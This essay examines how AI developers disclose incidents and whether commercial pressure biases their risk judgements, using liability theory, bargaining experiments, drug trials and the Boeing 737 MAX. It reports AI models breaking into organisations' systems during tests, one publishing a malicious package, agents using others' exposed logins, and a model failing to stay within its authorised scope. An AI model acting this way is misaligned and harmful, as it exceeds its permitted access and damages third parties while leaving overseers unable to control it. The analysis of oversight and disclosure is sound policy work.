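Anthropic announced on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI came forward, that its models had broken into three organisations. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the break-ins happened during misconfigured tests that went back to April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. At least three months passed between the earliest break-in and the announcement.

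Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian hearing that after the Hugging Face attack his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts, looked for break-ins at Australian government sites and found none. He said Anthropic would notify the Australian authorities within days if it found one. The timing of the July announcement suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic either to search its records or to publish what it had already found, but it doesn't show which.

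Google confirmed about 19 September, after a press report, that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. The journalists' source may have been someone at Google or at one of the companies. The confirmation does not show whether Google had known since May and said nothing, in which case a reporting duty would have helped, or had learned only recently, in which case it needed better monitoring. Officials could find out by demanding the first internal record of the incident. Such evidence showed that OpenAI knew of the Medicare break-in by 12 August.

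### Incidents that never reach the list

These four incidents are on record because they were both discovered and made public. The record would not include a break-in that neither the victim nor the developer noticed, or one that a developer found and kept to itself. Some victims may notice an intruder and never learn that it was an AI model. Hugging Face knew that its attacker was an AI system, but not which one, until it compared notes with OpenAI. A smaller company might have recorded the attack as an ordinary hack.

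The number of known incidents depends heavily on how hard developers look. On 28 July, OpenAI reported a small number of cases in which its models had used other people's exposed login details, but no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. By 6 October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unintended actions by its agents. The two figures aren't quite comparable, and some of the incidents may have been new, but most of the increase probably came from OpenAI searching harder. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants developers to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious.

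Comparing companies by the number of incidents they disclose is risky, because a developer that never searched its records could have none to disclose. Orr's answer that Anthropic had looked and found no Australian cases is more informative than no answer, but how much more depends on how many break-ins the search would have caught.

A regulator could estimate how many break-ins a developer has missed. Suppose ten victims, working only from their own records, trace break-ins to one developer's computers. The developer, without seeing their reports, has listed 100 break-ins. If eight of the ten victims are on that list, the developer's search catches about 80% of cases, and the true total is about 125. If only two are on it, the total is nearer 500. Biologists count fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch are marked.

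The estimate would probably be too low, because both sides are more likely to notice large, noisy break-ins and may both miss quiet ones like the Medicare case. It would also need enough victims who could trace an attack themselves. The regulator would have to get the developer's list before the victims' reports became public, or the developer could add the cases it had missed.

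## Whether commercial pressure biases developers' judgements of risk

A developer that lists too few break-ins may have searched badly or may not have wanted to find more. Commercial pressure can distort what a company reports, what it believes and how much risk it will accept. Each needs its own remedy, and even in theory the threat of paying damages corrects only one of them.

### Hiding a risk, misjudging it and leaving others to bear it

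Suppose a model has a fault that gives it a 5% chance of causing $2 billion of harm. Delaying the release to fix the fault would cost the developer $40 million. The expected harm is $100 million, so society would be better off with the delay. The table shows three developers that would all release the model immediately if nobody could sue them.

| Developer | Damages it expects to pay if victims can sue | What it does |
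|---|---|---|
| Knows the risk is 5%, but the harm would fall on others | $100 million | Delays |
| Believes the risk is 1% | $20 million | Releases |
| Knows the risk is 5%, and hides a test result so that only a quarter of claims succeed | $25 million | Releases |

A developer may judge the risk accurately but still release a model too early because others would bear the harm. Liability for that harm would lead it to delay, as long as it can pay damages and its victims sue. Liability has less effect on a developer that wrongly believes the risk is 1%, like the optimist in the staged-release example, because it underestimates the damages it should expect to pay. The developer that hid its test result has lowered its expected damages by making it harder for victims to win in court. A duty to file the result with a regulator would restore their chance of winning, while higher damages alone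 would give the developer more reason to hide such results.

Real cases are rarely this clear-cut. A manager who hopes a bad result was a fluke may leave it out of a report without thinking she is concealing something.

### Two sides reading the same file

The best evidence that self-interest distorts honest judgement comes from a mock lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Students worked in pairs, one as the defendant and the other as the plaintiff, who claimed $100,000. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and reports, then predicted what a judge had awarded after reading the same material. They earned money or course credit for a close guess. Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. The judge had awarded $30,560.

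In Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues' *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), some pairs of negotiators learned which side they were on before reading the case file and others only afterwards. About 28% of the pairs who knew their side first failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and got largely similar results. Across the original series of experiments, plaintiffs predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did.

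Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, then tried to reduce the bias by asking 23 of 49 pairs of business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. In those pairs, the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by an average of $4,676, compared with $21,783 in the other pairs. One of the 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26. In earlier research, telling people about the bias had not worked, because they expected it in their opponent but not in themselves.

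Nobody in these experiments had private information, and everybody had a reason to predict accurately, so the gap must have come from how people read the evidence. The defendants also tended to underestimate what a court would make them pay. A developer with the same bias would underestimate both the risk and the threat of a lawsuit, so liability would do little to correct this kind of mistake.

The size of the bias matters too. A twofold difference between opposing sides is modest, and in Shavell's model a twofold underestimate does society little harm. But developers may be prone to larger errors than the students, who all knew that the award lay between nothing and $100,000. Someone estimating the chance that a new model will help to cause a disaster has no such limits, and could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without noticing.

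Developers could easily copy the exercise. Before a release decision, a developer could have the people who favour release write down the best case against it. But unlike the students' lists, a company's list could be used against it by a plaintiff, so its lawyers might insist on keeping it vague. A regulator could promise to keep such lists confidential, though it would need a law to keep them out of court.

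### What happens when the maker pays for the trial

Drug trials show the same pressure affecting real companies. The standard source is a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. It combined 75 studies comparing industry-funded trials with others, covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Trials paid for by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked. *Standardization of laparoscopic intraperitoneal onlay mesh repair for incisional hernia*, a surgical paper that quotes this estimate, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37 and notes that the estimate is based on 25 of the 75 studies.

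If half of independent trials were favourable, this would mean that about 64% of sponsored ones were. According to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, an earlier version of the review, covering 48 studies, also found that sponsored research was less likely to report harms. The 2017 version had only four usable papers on that question and was inconclusive.

Sponsors could produce this figure without misjudging their products. If sponsored and independent trials succeeded equally often, and independent researchers published everything, sponsors could create the whole gap by leaving 43% of their disappointing trials unpublished. That is plausible, since an even larger share of the disappointing antidepressant trials never appeared in a journal. Sponsors might also choose a weak rival drug for comparison, or test only products that are likely to succeed. Lundh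 and colleagues concluded that the usual measures of trial quality could not explain the gap, so a reader who examined each trial carefully might still not find the cause.

Checking that each test was well run is not enough to audit an AI developer, because a developer can run every test properly and still get a flattering picture by choosing which tests to run. Researchers found bias in medicine by comparing large numbers of trials according to who had paid for them. They could do the same for AI by having independent testers and testers paid by the developer examine the same models, then comparing the results. The British AI Security Institute's agreement with OpenAI's rating of Astra would count as one such comparison, but a meaningful average would need dozens.

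### Boeing's assessment of its own aircraft

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a regulator can miss a manufacturer's misjudgement. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a program called MCAS kept pushing the nose down because a single sensor was sending it wrong readings. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

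Boeing assumed that if MCAS switched on by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator test, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. It later let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as first planned, and the Seattle Times reported that some FAA engineers never saw an updated assessment.

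The case involved both misjudgement and concealment. The assumption about pilots was wrong but may have been sincere. However, in January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines.

It is much harder to blame the crashes on Boeing expecting others to bear the losses. Few companies face liability as reliably as aircraft makers. Investigators examine every crash, the victims' families are easy to identify, and Boeing could afford to pay. The grounding cost it some $20 billion. If liability were enough to make a company see its own risks clearly, Boeing should have seen them. One possible reply is that the company pays the damages, while a manager under pressure to deliver an aircraft on time may lose little if it crashes years later. Boeing's chief executive, for example,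 lost his job but left with tens of millions of dollars.

The regulator's judgement did not protect passengers either. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second one crashed less than five months after the first.

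Regulators of frontier AI rely on developers in much the same way when they accept summaries written by the companies. A developer's conclusion depends on a few assumptions, such as how quickly its staff would notice a misbehaving agent. The 2012 simulator result suggests that regulators should ask for every test of those assumptions, including the ones that went badly.

### One week to test GPT-4o

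The best-documented accusation against an AI developer concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. A Washington Post investigation reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. Three anonymous sources told the newspaper that members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry.

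A member of the OpenAI team responsible for the tests confirmed that they had taken one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said that this was long enough. The team had rehearsed beforehand and had agreed with executives to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. A spokesperson denied cutting corners. Even the critics had expected the model to pass. OpenAI's admissions are therefore fairly strong evidence that the launch date shaped the testing, but weak evidence that the company misjudged the risk.

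A lawsuit has since expanded the accusation. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the company compressed "months of planned safety evaluation" into a week, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled staff who wanted more time. No court has accepted these claims, and the newspaper article mentions neither the planned months of evaluation nor Altman's intervention.

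Some of the supporting details are weaker than they look. The Raines cite William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who described a pattern of rushed safety work, as if he were talking about this launch, but according to the Post he had resigned in February, three months earlier. They also present the departure of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, as a reaction to the launch, but he had been absent from the company since November. The week of tests covered hazards such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so another month of them might have revealed nothing about how the model talks to a suicidal teenager.

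A different allegation bears more directly on his death. The Raines point out that GPT-4o scored 100% on refusing to give instructions for self-harm when testers asked one question at a time. When OpenAI retested GPT-4o with longer conversations for the GPT-5 system card, the score fell to 73.5%. Harder questions could explain some of the drop, but OpenAI acknowledged on the day the Raines sued that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It is unclear from the complaint whether OpenAI learned this from its tests before release or in the months afterwards. If it knew beforehand, it hid a risk, but if it found out later, it had chosen an unrealistic test, perhaps innocently. The lawsuit may force OpenAI to produce internal documents that could settle the question.

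The Raines also allege that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse outright to reproduce copyrighted text, but only to "take extra care" over suicide. They see this as proof of the company's priorities. It could equally be evidence that the threat of liability influences developers, since copyright owners are organised, well funded and were already suing OpenAI. The difference also has an innocent explanation, because refusing to talk to someone in distress might hurt them, whereas refusing to print song lyrics hurts nobody.

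### Many complaints, few sources

More lawsuits do not necessarily mean more evidence, because several complaints may repeat the same newspaper article. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Its account of the GPT-4o launch, as summarised in Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, closely follows the Raines'. In October, eight more states and several private plaintiffs filed 13 complaints in two days. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share the same lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical.

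The states mainly allege that OpenAI had no basis for claiming its products were safe. They also rely on the company's admissions about the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI published far more about the attack than the law required. Within two months plaintiffs were using those disclosures against it, and other developers will have noticed. This is the clearest example so far of the danger Ramakrishnan describes, though nobody can see which disclosures companies decide against as a result.

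### What employees say

Employees see things that outsiders cannot, and many have spoken publicly. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn". They wrote that AI companies have a great deal of non-public information about the risks of their systems, only weak duties to share it with governments, and financial reasons to avoid oversight. They asked to be released from confidentiality agreements that stopped them from raising concerns. The letter is good evidence that insiders believed companies were not sharing information, but it did not describe any particular hidden danger, which the agreements may have prevented.

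Jan Leike, who led an OpenAI team working on the control of future systems, was more specific when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. His claim deserves more weight than an anonymous quotation or a complaint because he made it under his own name and had witnessed the events.

In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested. Giving up money makes it more likely that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong. His warning was also about AI in general, so it provides little evidence of whether Anthropic misjudged one of its own models.

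Neither the people who resign in protest nor those who remain are a representative sample of a company's staff, and many who remain own shares that would lose value if a release were delayed. The mock lawsuit suggests that both groups could read the same test results and sincerely disagree. An anonymous survey of everyone who worked on a model's safety tests, taken before its release, would be more informative than the views of either group. American law protects some employees who report dangers, but it cannot produce a representative sample.

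### Promises that gave way

It is easier to check whether developers kept their public promises about safety than whether they believed their risk estimates. In July 2023, OpenAI promised Leike's team 20% of its computing power over four years. Citing unnamed sources, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the company never delivered it. Florida alleges that the team got 1% to 2%, on older chips. OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it.

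If the allegation is right, the team received 5–10% of what OpenAI had promised. The company might answer that its promise covered four years and did not require it to provide a fifth of the computers in the first, but that answer is weaker now that the team no longer exists. The episode shows that safety research lost out to products when they competed for the same chips, despite the company's public commitment, though not that anyone at OpenAI misjudged a risk.

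Anthropic openly changed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version of the company's safety policy had dropped the pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. It also said that tests often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

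The argument about competitors can be correct. Suppose a pause would cost Anthropic $1 billion and would prevent $5 billion of expected harm if every developer paused. If rivals would release similar models anyway and cause 90% of the same harm, pausing alone would prevent only $500 million, so even a company that cared about everyone's losses as much as its own would carry on. But if rivals would cause only 70% of the harm, pausing alone would prevent $1.5 billion and would be worthwhile. The company estimates this percentage itself, and it has a strong interest in a high estimate.

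Anthropic was open about the change and probably did not misjudge the danger. It accepted a risk that others would partly bear, and explained why. Liability that applied to every developer would help somewhat, because rivals would also have to consider the damages they might owe if they raced ahead. A rule requiring all developers to pause under the same conditions would address the problem more directly, and companies would no longer be the ones to judge who has a lead.

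### When developers hold a model back

OpenAI and Anthropic have also given up revenue out of caution. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the release of GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened its security (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic had already held back Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing. These decisions indicate that the two companies' judgement does not always favour release.

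It is hard to know why OpenAI delayed. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so another attack like the one on Hugging Face could have cost its owners dearly. Political scrutiny may also have influenced the decision, since Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to both companies about their security practices the day before OpenAI announced the delay. Liability may have mattered too, because a company that released a model it knew overstepped its instructions would have little defence if the model then broke into somebody's network. Or the people in charge may simply have been alarmed by what they saw.

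These explanations lead to the same decision in this case but to different ones elsewhere. Fear of lawsuits should make a company careful about harms that a victim can trace and prove, and less careful about harms too large for it to pay for. Concern for reputation should make it cautious about hazards in the news and much less cautious about internal use that customers never hear of. A company that fears regulation should become less cautious when politicians lose interest. Only a sincere judgement that the model is dangerous would lead to the same care in all these situations.

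By that standard, Project Glasswing is the most persuasive example, because Anthropic announced it before any of the break-ins of 2026 had become public. OpenAI made its decisions after a scandal, and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost the company less than it seems, since the AI Security Institute had published tests of the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 1 December.

OpenAI did lose something by the August delay, and it at least acted quickly on bad news. The most important question for liability is whether it would do the same in a quiet year with a competitor about to launch. The GPT-4o launch is the closest thing to a test of that.

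### Whether companies exaggerate the danger

A frightening announcement can also advertise a product. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it claimed, as Ramakrishnan quotes, that its model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser". A bank that reads this learns that the model is dangerous, and may also want to buy access to it. Dire warnings could also benefit a large developer if they persuaded governments to adopt rules that only large companies could afford to follow.

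Developers probably profit most from claiming that a model is extraordinarily capable and that they have it under control. Commercial interest would then push their estimates of the model's abilities up and their estimates of the remaining risk down. Asking only whether companies overstate or understate risk would miss these biases, because they could cancel out in a single overall figure.

Outsiders can check claims about a model's abilities more easily than assurances that its safeguards will hold. Software makers can confirm whether a reported flaw exists, and government laboratories can run their own tests. Assurances about safeguards depend on the company's word, and the eight states are suing over such assurances. Customers have much less reason to sue a company for exaggerating the danger of its product.

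A regulator can also consider what a company loses by making a statement about risk. When OpenAI rated Astra at its Critical level, it had to restrict access and spend money on security, so the rating is more credible than a remark about human extinction in an interview. A low rating that allows a release deserves the closest check, because the company benefits from it immediately.

### How to measure the bias

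None of this evidence measures how biased AI developers' judgements are. Measuring that would require recording developers' predictions before a release and scoring them afterwards. A developer might predict, for example, whether outsiders would defeat a particular safeguard within 30 days, whether an agent would enter a system without permission within six months, or whether a government laboratory would rate the model more dangerous than the company had.

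The usual score for a prediction is

(p − o)²,

where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who put the chance at 5% scores 0.90 if the event happens, and someone who put it at 40% scores 0.36. Lower is better. A developer with useful private knowledge should score better on average than outsiders who saw only the public documents.

Bias would show up as errors in one direction. Suppose a company gives each of 40 events a 5% chance of happening, so it expects two to happen, and six do. If its estimates were right and the events were independent, the chance of six or more would be about 1.4%. Smaller biases take more predictions to detect. If events a company rates at 5% actually happen 10% of the time, an evaluator would need around 170 predictions to have an 80% chance of noticing. If events it rates at 0.5% actually happen 5% of the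 time, about 60 predictions would give the same chance.

A developer that released a new model every two months and made 20 predictions about each could supply 170 predictions in under a year and a half. A careful evaluator would want more, because one unexpected weakness could make several predictions fail together. Disasters are too rare for predictions about them to be scored this way, so the method would have to rely on lesser events that tend to come before disasters. It would be of little use for a new kind of disaster that gave no warning.

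Errors in one direction would still not prove that commercial pressure caused them. The AI Security Institute sells nothing, yet its forecast for Zero Energy was too optimistic, as was Anthropic's earlier estimate of its own alignment risk. Rapid progress could explain both errors. A government laboratory should therefore answer the same forecasting questions as the company, with access to the same test results. If the company is more optimistic than the laboratory, the difference is more likely to come from the company's interests.

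A third set of predictions, made anonymously by the company's safety staff, would help to distinguish the failures. If the staff expect much more trouble than the company officially forecasts, the company is probably hiding something. If the staff and the company agree but prove too optimistic, while the government laboratory predicts better, the staff and the company are misjudging the risk. If the official forecast is accurate and the company releases the model even though the expected harm to others exceeds the benefit, the company understood the risk and accepted it on other people's behalf.
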